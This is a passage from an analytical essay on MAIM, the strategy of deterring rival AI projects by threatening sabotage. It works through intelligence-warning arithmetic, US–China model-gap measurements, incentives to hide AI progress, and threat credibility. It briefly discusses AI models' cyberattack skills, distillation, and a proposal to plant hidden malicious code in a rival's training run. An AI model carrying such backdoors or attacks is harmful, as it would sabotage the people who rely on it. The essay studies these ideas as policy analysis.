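| Belief before any intelligence | Belief after a warning | Belief if analysts find nothing | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | Holds back even after a warning |
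| 5% | 29.6% | 1.2% | Just holds back after a warning |
| 6% | 34% | 1.4% | Attacks after a warning |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | Attacks after a warning |
| 70% | 95% | 34% | Attacks even without a warning |

Two advisers who read the same intelligence report could recommend opposite policies because one initially put the chance that the rival had crossed the threshold at 5% and the other at 6%. A government that starts at 70% will attack even if its analysts find nothing, because the analysts miss a fifth of real crossings. A government that starts at 10% and attacks after every warning will hit a harmless project more often than a dangerous one.

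Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If analysts caught every real crossing, a warning would raise the estimated probability of a crossing from 5% to 34%. If they halved their false alarms, a warning would raise it to 46%. Without either improvement, a second warning from an independent source would raise it to 77%, but two agencies that study the same chip shipments are not independent.

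The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of projects. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies that develop frontier models. If twelve were harmless and each had an independent 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, Beijing would have a 72% chance of receiving at least one.

Imperfect detection also weakens the threat. If a government detects 80% of projects that cross the line, attacks after every warning, and succeeds in half its attacks, a project that crosses the line has only a 40% chance of being stopped. By the earlier arithmetic, a rival that stands to gain as much as it would lose goes ahead whenever that chance is below 50%.

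The 80%, 10% and 5% are invented, and a real government could not easily replace them with better figures. No intelligence agency has watched a rival automate its AI research, so none has a track record for judging when that has happened. Leaders would have to start from a guess, which fear may affect.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, argues that many Americans are still shaken by DeepSeek and worry that China has some secret advantage, even though tests keep showing it behind. She says they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into better AI.

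### Measuring the gap

Tests of released models are a better starting point than fear for leaders estimating a rival's progress. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures something narrower, the gap in cyberattack skills between the best private models and the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both open-weight models in this comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were Chinese. The institute warns that the result can't be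 used to judge the gap in other skills.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested the same two models across several fields. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed at the level of an American model released eight months earlier, while DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of about two months. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model from December 2025.

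| Model | Lag by the developer's account | Lag on UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Lag on its simulated networks | Lag by CAISI's overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months | 5 months | More than 7 months | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | About 2 months or less | 4 months | Just under 7 months | About 6 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American model both scored 96% on one mathematics contest. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and the American model 78%. Developers can choose which results to advertise, and governments may also have reasons to favor certain results. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, which makes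 it harder to pick tests that give the answer it wanted.

How large a lead looks also depends on the unit used to measure it. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But a small difference in score can correspond to a long lead in time. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models in early 2026 trailed private ones by eight points, or about 5% of the score, which Epoch AI equates with four months.

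Even a perfect test would leave some uncertainty about how far behind a rival is, because companies release models at irregular intervals. The blog scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains the problem. Suppose American models score 100 in March and 110 in August, and a Chinese model scores 104 in December. The Chinese model is less than nine months behind, because it beat the March model, but more than four months behind, because it hasn't matched the August one. A straight line between the two American scores gives an estimate of seven months.

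All these figures describe released models, but a government deciding whether to attack needs to know about unreleased ones. The ChinaTalk article notes that American developers often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the American lead.

The estimates are most useful to the country in front. If no American company has automated its research and China is at least four months behind, Washington can be fairly confident that China has not automated its research either, though it could still be wrong about a secret project or an unfamiliar design. Even if Beijing knows it is seven months behind the United States, it cannot tell from that gap whether the United States is seven months or seven years from superintelligence.

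### How much time a warning leaves

Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if a government can detect and respond to dangerous work within the rival's breakout time. That looks feasible if automated research takes months to years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest, but not if it takes days to weeks, the range they attribute to Abecassis.

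Arnold also doubts that spying, or inspections that rely on AI tools nobody has built yet, could keep up with a very fast breakthrough.

Suppose intelligence agencies have a 30% chance each month of discovering automated research in progress, and their government then needs a month to decide and attack. If the research takes a year, the government has a 98% chance of acting in time. If it takes six months, the chance falls to 83%, and if it takes three months, to 51%. If it takes a month or less, the government has no chance. An agency that learned of new models only when companies released them, two months late, would lose two months of a three-month warning period.

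Nobody has run such a process, so experience can't settle the dispute. The slower estimate has support because new designs need training and testing, which take chips and time. The faster one is plausible if AI researchers can find large software improvements that run on the chips they already have. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about most projections, but their threat would fail completely if one of the faster projections were correct.

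They say that if drawing the line at automated research proves too late, states could use transparency measures to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. Earlier lines would give governments more time but less reason to attack.

### Keeping thieves out while letting rivals look in

A state could get earlier warning by spying more, but only if its rival left its AI companies open to spies. Barnett and Scher write that security has to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see the project's progress and sabotage it.

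Some level of security might keep out a criminal gang but not a major intelligence agency, which has far more skill and patience. But AI is making gangs more capable. UK AISI's results suggest that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have hacking skills that only the best private models had four to seven months earlier. Developers cannot take these models back once they are released. An attempt by GLM-5.2 to break into a simulated company network cost about $46. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a well-protected AI company would be a much harder target. Even so, as open-weight models improve, they narrow the range of security levels that would stop a gang but not a government.

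A state that can inspect a rival's AI research can also copy it. Chinese agents who read an American company's research notes to find out how close it was to superintelligence would also learn how to get closer themselves. Even ordinary customers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk reports that a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with an American developer's models, aimed at skills such as software engineering. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

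The leader loses more from being watched than the follower does. American companies already have commercial reasons to keep everyone out, and their government would have to persuade them to tolerate Chinese spies for the sake of stability. Tighter security would protect their lead, but Beijing would have to guess more about their work and might suspect that they were hiding a breakthrough.

### Does MAIM make the problem worse?

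Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility into rivals' progress makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's stabilising measures would reduce the danger. A frightened government could misread a rival's data centre even if nobody had proposed a policy of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but MAIM could change what governments do about it. They expect sabotage to become more accepted as officials grasp the danger, so that states can easily justify it at home and abroad. An attacker would then expect less harm to itself. In the earlier example, a government that expected heavy retaliation needed to be 80% sure before it attacked, so a warning that left it 47% sure would not have been enough. If sabotage became acceptable and the government expected no more harm from attacking than in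 the starting case, the same warning would lead it to attack.

Better information could make up for this. If verification cut false alarms from 10% to 2%, a warning would raise a 10% belief to 82%, and a harmless project would be much less likely to be attacked. MAIM may therefore reduce the danger that Arnold describes if states achieve transparency first, but it adds to that danger if they accept sabotage before they can see into each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect transparency to come second, arguing that states will not rush to adopt verification until deterrence gives them a reason to.

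## Why would a state hide or understate its AI progress?

Washington's simplest way to learn how far Chinese AI has advanced would be to ask Beijing. Analysts can make honest mistakes when they assess a data centre, and a truthful answer would correct many of them. Two governments that want to avoid a needless attack seem to have good reason to tell the truth.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers why governments fail to settle their disputes without fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each would lose $20 by fighting. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from war and will accept no less in a settlement, so no division of the money satisfies both. Fully rational governments with the same evidence would agree about who would probably win, so they can disagree only if at least one has private information, meaning facts that the other lacks. But the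 two sides could share those facts and avoid war. In 1914, for example, German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

Each side has reasons to misrepresent what it knows. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or scare off a challenger. It may also hide its strength if revealing it would make its forces vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. In Fearon's model, a defender announces what it would fight for, and a challenger then decides how much of a disputed good to seize. If a tough announcement led the challenger to take less, every defender would make one, whether or not it meant to fight. The challenger therefore learns nothing from the announcement and takes the same amount regardless.

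A strong state can prove its strength through costly signals, which are actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and staking a leader's reputation at home. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, a state close to superintelligence has a strong incentive to look weak, because rivals may sabotage its project if they learn how advanced it is.

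### A claim that tells the rival nothing

In the starting case of the earlier rule for preventive attack, a state loses 100 points if its rival succeeds and 15 points by attacking, and an attack has an even chance of working, so the tipping point is 30%. Suppose these numbers apply to a Chinese project that is either far ahead, and will bring a decisive advantage unless an attack stops it, or far behind, and never will. Beijing knows which is true. Washington thinks there is a 25% chance that the project is far ahead, and asks Beijing whether it is.

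Beijing says its project is behind whether or not that is true, because admitting that it is ahead would bring an attack. Washington hears the same answer either way, so it still puts the chance that the project is ahead at 25% and holds back. Hiding therefore allows an advanced project to finish.

Now suppose Washington starts out believing there is a 40% chance that Beijing's project is advanced. Beijing again says the project is behind, but it would say so either way, so Washington still believes 40% and attacks. If the project is advanced, Beijing has lost nothing by lying, since the truth would also have brought an attack. But if the project is behind, Beijing is attacked over an advanced project it doesn't have, and would strongly want to prove its weakness.

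Concealment hurts Washington in both cases. At 25%, Washington holds back, and its expected loss is 25 points. If it knew the truth and attacked only advanced projects, its expected loss would be 16.25. At 40%, it attacks, and the figures are 35 and 26. The extra loss of about nine points comes from the risk of leaving a dangerous project alone in the first case and of attacking a harmless one in the second.

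Beijing has to hide an advanced project only because Washington is prepared to attack it. If Beijing doubted that Washington would ever attack, it could announce its progress freely. The threat that Hendrycks and colleagues want everyone to know about therefore gives each state a stronger reason to hide the progress its rival needs to see.

Honesty would also help less here than in an ordinary dispute. Sharing information normally helps two states find a bargain, but here the advanced state would be revealing that it was about to become much stronger, and it could not commit itself to using that strength with restraint. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the approach of superintelligence and treats this commitment problem as the more important one. If that is right, Beijing could not protect an advanced project by telling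 the truth about it unless it was also willing to stop the project.

### Feigned weakness

In late 1950, United Nations forces under American command were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China wanted to keep them away from the border and moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. The troops took mountain roads and hid by day, and officers could shoot any man who moved when an aircraft appeared. In late November, American commanders thought they faced about 70,000 Chinese troops. By hiding its deployment, China gave up the chance that it would deter the advance.

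*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models why a strong state might hide its strength. A state makes a demand, and its opponent, which doesn't know whether the state is weak or strong, either accepts or goes to war. Before fighting, the opponent can mobilise extra forces, but this uses resources and is worthwhile only against a strong state. A strong state therefore wants to look strong while bargaining but weak if war follows. In some equilibria (sets of plans from which neither side gains by departing alone), it sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak state would, giving up a better settlement for a chance to fight an unprepared opponent.

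The strong state can't feign weakness every time by making a modest demand. Suppose the opponent initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the state is strong, and mobilises whenever it puts that chance above 30%. In the model, the strong state then feigns weakness about 64% of the time. Out of 100 cases, roughly 26 modest demands come from strong states and 60 from weak ones, so an opponent that sees a modest demand puts the chance that the state is strong at exactly 30%. If strong states feigned weakness more often, the opponent would start mobilising after modest demands too.

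One surprising result is that a strong state feigns weakness less often when its opponent would suffer more from being caught unprepared, because the opponent mobilises as a precaution. Governments that greatly fear a sudden leap in a rival's AI would be hard to lull into complacency, but they would also attack harmless projects more readily.

Some scholars believe China wanted the war in Korea. If so, China lost nothing by failing to deter it, and the case is weaker support for Slantchev's model. Slantchev rejects that view. His model shows why a rival that stays quiet may still be strong, so if Beijing said little about AI and asked for little in negotiations, Washington could not safely conclude that Beijing was weak.

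*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2018) argues that truly weak states, like strong ones, may conceal what they have because an uninformed enemy may choose the wrong strategy. In the AI example, suppose the attackers can hit only one of two data centres and don't know which one houses the project. Their chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the tipping point rises from 30% to 60%, so at a belief of 40% Washington would no longer attack. A backward developer could protect itself by hiding where it works, without proving how advanced it is.

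### Why secrecy returns

Even if two governments exchanged all their secrets once, they might have reason to start keeping new ones. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no private information. Each invests in military strength, they bargain, and they fight if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, states have reason to keep each other uncertain about how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use the result to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

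To see how such uncertainty could arise, suppose everyone knows exactly how much a state will arm, and its strength always secures a peaceful settlement. The state would never use the weapons, so it could secretly buy fewer and still get the same settlement. Its rival would expect this and demand better terms, which would give the state a reason to arm again. Neither a predictably high nor a predictably low level of arms can last, so each side varies what it does and hides its choice.

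In 2014 the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro applied a similar idea to preventive war. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in a programme that will later make it much stronger. Its rival sees only imperfect evidence of that decision and can attack before the programme matures. If the rival could see the decision reliably, and the expected shift in power was large compared with the losses from war, the threat of attack would deter the state from investing, and the rival would have no reason to attack.

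That kind of peace breaks down when the evidence is poor. If the state never invested, its rival would stop attacking on suspicion, and a secret programme would become attractive, but if it always invested, its rival would always attack. The two can therefore settle into a pattern in which some secret programmes succeed and some attacks hit a state that had no programme. Of these models, this one is the closest to MAIM. It implies that if AI projects were easy to see, a threat of sabotage could keep the peace without anyone carrying it out.

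### When silence counts as an admission

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that concealment can break down when people can prove what they say. Suppose used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, with equal numbers of each. Sellers can prove a car's value at no cost, and buyers pay for any car without proof the average value of all such cars.

1. If no seller offers proof, buyers pay $3,000. Sellers with cars worth $4,000 and $5,000 prove their value to get more.
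2. The remaining cars are worth $2,000 on average, so sellers with $3,000 cars offer proof as well.
3. The average falls to $1,500, and sellers with $2,000 cars follow.
4. Only sellers of $1,000 cars are left, and buyers treat silence as proof of the worst.

If states could prove their AI was backward this easily, Washington's 40% problem would disappear. Every state with a backward project would prove it, and Washington would attack only the projects whose owners stayed silent, without needing to catch anyone lying.

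The argument fails for AI because a state can prove that it has a capability far more easily than it can prove that it lacks one. A company can show that its model can break into a test network. But a failed test doesn't prove that the company lacks this capability, because it may have a better model that it didn't test. A trained model is a file that can be copied, so finding nothing in one building is weak evidence that there is no copy in another. A government may not even know everything its own companies have built.

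The table shows what happens if only some states with backward projects can prove that they are behind. It assumes that every state that can prove this does so, and that no state with an advanced project can.

| Washington's starting belief that a project is far ahead | Share of backward projects that offer proof | Belief about a project that offers none | What Washington does |
|---|---|---|---|
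| 25% | None | 25% | Holds back |
| 25% | Half | 40% | Attacks |
| 40% | None | 40% | Attacks |
| 40% | Half | 57% | Attacks |
| Either | All | 100% | Attacks |

Better proof can endanger harmless projects that still can't provide it. Suppose Washington starts out believing there is a 25% chance that a rival's project is advanced. If no project offers proof that it is behind, Washington doesn't attack the silent ones. Once more than about 22% of backward projects offer proof, Washington starts attacking those that don't, including many that are also behind. Similarly, a tool that let some AI companies prove what their computers were doing would make the others look more suspicious, even if they had simply not installed it.

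### Doubt as a deterrent

Even perfect inspections may not end concealment. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes a large power facing a small one that may have tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The small power can invite inspectors who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. The large power's leader may be a dove who will not attack, a hawk who will attack regardless, or an opportunist who attacks an unarmed country but is normally deterred by an armed one. The small power's leader also has a small chance of being "crazy" and might then share weapons with terrorists, but inspectors cannot tell whether the leader is crazy.

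An unarmed small power may refuse inspections because an opportunistic large power would attack if it learned the truth. An armed one may refuse because the large power could take its weapons as a sign that its leader is crazy. So a small power can stay silent in this model, whereas sellers in the used-car market would end up disclosing what they know. The model always has one equilibrium in which the small power reveals everything and another in which it reveals nothing. If weapons in crazy hands were less frightening, so that showing weapons always made an attack less likely, full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

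Baliga and Sjöström also find that ambiguity can make both countries better off. Doubt about whether an unarmed country has weapons gives it some of the protection of real ones, so it has less reason to buy them. A tough demand for inspections removes that protection and makes the country more likely to arm. But ambiguity also means that some opportunists will attack an armed country that they would have left alone had they known about its weapons.

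Iraq is their main example. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and appears to have kept others uncertain in both periods. He told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, but rejected a suggestion that the government remove all doubt because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack, including Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s. But the doubt that might deter Iran also alarmed the United States, which invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

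Iraq also had trouble proving that its weapons were gone. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of them without inspectors present, and it could not fully document this later. When it declared in December 2002 that it had none, American officials treated the gaps in its account as evidence of hidden weapons. Openness might not have prevented the war, because some American leaders may have been hawks in the model's sense, ready to attack whatever Iraq proved. Saddam's motives also remain hard to establish.

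In this model the opportunist attacks a rival that is weak, whereas under MAIM a state attacks a rival that is about to become strong. A country that is behind may want its enemies to think it already has powerful AI weapons, while a country that is ahead may want them to think it has none, so both would turn inspectors away.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The Soviet Union shows how much a state can gain by overstating its capabilities. It tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. Some American forecasts predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of these missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap".

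The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. Khrushchev's claims had been believable because Sputnik was a real achievement and Soviet territory was closed. The claims made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was for a few years, but they also strengthened the case for the American missile build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

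Khrushchev claimed to have missiles he could already fire. In general, a state discourages an attack by claiming weapons that are ready to use and playing down those it is still developing. If Beijing convinces Washington that it can already retaliate heavily with AI-driven cyberweapons, the tipping point rises to 80%, as in the earlier example. If Beijing instead claimed that superintelligence was a year away, Washington would be more afraid but would have no reason to expect worse retaliation.

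A state may find it hard to claim that its model is excellent at hacking without suggesting that the model is also good at AI research, since a model with one ability probably has the other. A government may also want prestige, which usually requires it to show what it has. Companies need to impress investors, customers and recruits, and foreign intelligence agencies will read whatever the companies publish to do so.

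### What AI developers reveal

So far, developers seem more eager to advertise their progress than to hide it. OpenAI announced an automated research intern and Anthropic published its 26% figure, both signs of progress towards the line Hendrycks and colleagues would draw. The companies were probably thinking more about customers, investors and regulators than foreign saboteurs, although they may also have felt obliged to warn the public.

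There is also evidence that developers exaggerate. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model came much closer to the American leaders in DeepSeek's own tests than in CAISI's, though CAISI may have its own reasons to show that China is behind. Anyone can download the model, so outsiders can check whether DeepSeek has overstated its abilities. But they can't check in this way whether a developer has published a mediocre model and kept a better one to itself.

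American developers keep models private for months, according to ChinaTalk. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that companies sometimes held finished models back for many months around 2023, but that by 2025 outside testing before release often lasted only days or weeks. He blames competition for the change, and he worries about safety. Shorter delays would make public releases a better guide to the models companies have. Neither account shows that a developer kept a model private to mislead a foreign government, and testing and cost are more ordinary reasons for a delay.

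Chinese developers have released many of their best models openly, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared sabotage. They may not feel close enough to superintelligence to be a target. Washington also can't tell from these releases whether the Chinese government has a separate secret project. Kreps suggests that China might calculate that secrecy offers it a first-mover advantage.

In the same volume, Mueller's advice for protecting an AI project from attack includes concealing its facilities. Kreps notes that a developer can copy, conceal or selectively disclose code. If one state opened its work to inspection and the other did not, the open state could be at a disadvantage, so each might wait for the other to go first.

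A developer could even understate its progress without saying anything false. Anthropic published both its finding of no sustained doubling in pace and the 26% figure, and nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead anyone. A less candid company could have published only the first.

Arnold goes further in his essay for AI Frontiers, warning that states may run disinformation campaigns to understate their progress. China might release false information to make the United States underestimate its progress, perhaps using advanced AI to design the campaign. He considers this rational for a state that wants to avoid sabotage and win the race. He gives no example of a government doing this, so the warning is conjecture, but a successful campaign would leave little public evidence.

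He adds that such a campaign would be especially destabilising if the United States detected it. In the example above, Washington leaves a silent project alone while it sees a 25% chance that the project is far ahead. If it caught Beijing publishing false test results and raised its estimate to 40%, it would attack, and Beijing could no longer prevent this by truthfully saying that it was behind.

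## Would a threat to attack an AI project be believed?

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company is about to automate its research, and Beijing threatens to attack the project unless Washington stops the work. Washington has to judge whether China could stop the project and whether its leaders are willing to try. It also has to decide whether to trust the accompanying assurance that the United States will be safe if it complies.

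### The choice facing the deterred side

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 points to the United States, and a project that China has stopped would be worth nothing. Holding back is worth 60, because the United States keeps the AI it already has and expects China to hold back too. If an American project crosses the red line, China attacks with probability *p*. An attack stops the project half the time. Either way, the United States loses another 20 points from the damage and the crisis that follows.

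A project that is attacked is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30 points on average. Crossing the line is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, or 100 − 70*p*. This falls below 60 once *p* exceeds 40/70, or about 0.57. So Washington may hold back even if it sees a 40% chance that Beijing is bluffing.

Now suppose Washington doubts that restraint will keep it safe, and so values restraint at only 40. Then *p* has to exceed 60/70, or about 0.86. China's weapons and its leaders' resolve haven't changed, but Washington has to be far surer of an attack before it holds back.

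| What Washington believes about an attack | *p* needed if restraint is worth 60 | *p* needed if restraint is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| It stops the project 90% of the time | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| It stops the project 20% of the time | None is enough | None is enough |
| It costs a further 60 points, not 20 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| It only delays the project, and late success is worth 70 | 0.80 | None is enough |

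Washington's estimate of *p* also has to allow for the chance that China never detects the project. If China detects 80% of the projects that cross the line, Washington will be deterred only if it is at least 71% sure that China would attack a project it had detected. If restraint is worth only 40, *p* must exceed 0.86 for deterrence to work. The detection rate limits *p* to 0.8, so Washington wouldn't be deterred even if it were certain that China would attack every project it detected.

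### Stopping a project or delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that sabotage would work because AI projects are so exposed, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such attacks would end a project. Cyberattacks alone may not be enough, and a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. A determined military programme might put its machines underground or spread the work over many sites. They credit some of their argument to *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. Abecassis also thinks that a maiming attack would not harm a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

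Chips can be a disappointing target because they can be replaced quickly. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock but leaves the chip factories alone. The country regains its old total in about seven months, and two years after the attack its stock is only about a month behind where it would have been. The true delay to the project would be longer, because the country also loses the research that the destroyed chips would have done in the meantime.

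The victim can also concentrate its surviving chips in one project. If the leading American project uses a quarter of the country's AI chips and an attack destroys half of the country's total, the government could still double the project's supply by giving it every surviving chip. It would have to take those chips from other companies, which might be unthinkable in peacetime but much easier after an attack.

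An attack on chip factories would do more lasting harm, because it would stop new chips from arriving. But most of the best chips come from Taiwan, and a Chinese attack there would risk the large war that sabotage is supposed to avoid. It would also threaten the supply of chips that Chinese developers want.

A delay can still deter if it is long compared with the leader's lead. Released American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If sabotage delayed the leading American project by six months and left Chinese AI untouched, it would erase nearly all of that lead. The United States would then reach superintelligence with China close behind, and might no longer gain a decisive advantage. The last row of the table shows such a case, where the prize shrinks from 100 to 70. But if the United States responded by delaying China by six months as well, it would restore its lead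 and the attack would achieve little.

The objection that sabotage only delays a project doesn't refute MAIM, whose supporters ask only for some years of restraint. But if each attack caused a delay of only months, China would have to attack repeatedly to delay the project for years, and the United States would learn from every attack. Washington's estimate of *p* should therefore reflect its doubts about the fourth or fifth attack as well as the first.

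### Proving that a hidden weapon exists

Most cyberweapons become less useful once a government reveals them, unlike a missile paraded through the capital. If Beijing proved that it could shut down a data centre by naming the software flaw it planned to use, the company would fix the flaw, perhaps within days. If Beijing kept the flaw secret, Washington would have only Beijing's word that the weapon existed.

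The size of the problem depends on how many methods the attacker has. Suppose China has five independent methods, each with a 30% chance of stopping the project. Together they give it an 83% chance. If it reveals one to prove its threat is real, the other four still give it a 76% chance. But if China has only one method, with a 50% chance of success, proving that it works leaves China with nothing. A state with many methods therefore loses little by demonstrating one, and its willingness to do so is evidence that it has more. However, the victim might respond by overhauling all of its security, which could block several of the remaining methods at once.

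A government can offer proof that reveals less. It might disclose a break-in it no longer needs, or point to its past attacks on other targets. Such evidence shows skill but not access to this project. Access also expires as companies replace their software and move to new buildings.

Delaney suggests a threat that might still work after being disclosed. China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had. Americans might then be unable to trust their own model with the military work that would give them a decisive advantage. Washington would have reason to discount a claim that China could make without planting anything. But it would also have to prove that the model was clean, and as with other hidden capabilities, failing to find malicious code doesn't show that there is none.

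Beijing therefore faces an awkward choice of threats. Its leaders would be most willing to use cyberattacks and quiet sabotage, but they would struggle to show in advance what these could do. A missile can clearly destroy a building, but Washington would doubt that China would fire one at the United States.

In reply to a related objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever is behind it. They are right about the developer's incentives, since a developer whose training run is ruined loses as much whether or not anyone claims responsibility. An unclaimed attack is also safer for the attacker, which makes it easier to believe that the attacker would carry it out. But an unclaimed attack does little to make the next threat more credible, because the victim may blame the failure on faulty equipment.

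### Showing the will to attack

Even a state with excellent weapons may not dare to use them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation could deter the maiming attack itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders considering sabotage would have to take that possibility into account. They might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. An American government that wanted to race could encourage that preference by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

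China would then need to show that it meant its threat. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, by spending something it won't get back whatever happens, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it fails to carry out its threat.

Sunk costs make a threat more believable by putting off bluffers. Suppose stopping an American project is worth 40 points to a Chinese government that is ready to fight over it, and 10 points to one that is bluffing. Only the government that is ready to fight would choose a military build-up that costs 15 points, because the bluffing one would lose 5 points even if Washington gave way at once.

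A leader who publicly vows to act ties his hands, because he will look weak at home if he backs down. The vow does him no harm if the rival backs down. He can instead sink costs by spending money on a military build-up, which he won't get back whatever the rival does. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although it creates a greater risk of war. A leader with tied hands may have to fight a rival who has refused to yield, while money already spent gives him no new reason to fight.

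Neither spending on weapons nor making a public vow does much to make a threat of covert sabotage believable. Rivals can't see what a government secretly spends on cyberweapons, and what they do see is little evidence of intent, because cyber forces routinely prepare attacks and a government with no intention of attacking would build the same weapons. A vow to carry out secret sabotage does little to commit a leader, because he could do nothing, hint that he had acted, and the public couldn't check. To bind himself, he would have to promise something visible, such as sanctions or a missile strike, which he would least like to be held to.

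Schelling described how a state might use a threat that nobody would deliberately carry out. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance." In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But either can move closer to the edge, where one of them might slip, and the other may give way before that happens.

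Suppose China and the United States would each lose 1,000 points in a war. China would not choose that war to avoid a loss of 100. But it might choose sabotage that carried a 3% risk of war, an expected loss of 30 points, if the sabotage had an even chance of preventing the 100-point loss. The United States faces the same risk of war, so its further loss from coming under attack rises from 20 points to 50. In the starting case, this lowers the *p* that Washington needs from 0.57 to 0.40.

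Sabotage of an AI project could escalate by accident in many ways. Malicious code could spread from a data centre to a hospital or an air base, or the victim could blame the wrong country. Both sides run this risk, so it can also deter the side making the threat. In the auction of risks that Fearon describes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, a government that believes it is about to lose its independence might well accept more risk than one that is only giving up a prize.

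MAIM's safeguards, such as remote data centres and an agreed escalation ladder, reduce this kind of pressure. They make sabotage safer, so Washington has less to fear from it beyond losing the project. That may well be a worthwhile tradeoff for the world, and it makes China more willing to carry out sabotage, but the threat then depends more on whether sabotage can stop a project.

### Does a state's record matter?

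Schelling thought a reputation for keeping threats was one of the few things worth fighting for, because rivals would judge a state's next threat by whether it had carried out the last one. But Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances, so a state that backs down once seldom gets a reputation for weakness among its enemies. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders had assessed threats in past crises, including how Germany judged Britain and France in the 1930s. He concluded that leaders mainly considered the balance of power and the stakes, and paid little attention to whether the other side had backed down before.

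Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued the opposite in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), which found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Their statistics and Press's case studies are hard to reconcile completely. A state may back down because it is weak, and other states may challenge it later for the same reason, so the pattern doesn't prove that backing down caused the later challenges. But Press's evidence comes from a small number of crises in which leaders had good information about each other's forces. Leaders might rely more on past behaviour when they lack that information.

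No state has an established record of attacking a rival's frontier AI project to stop it, and nobody knows how well an attack would work. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" and that little came of them. If reputation matters, that history makes a Chinese threat less believable. If Press is right, Washington should ignore the old warnings and consider what Beijing stands to lose this time, which could be far more than in the disputes behind those warnings.

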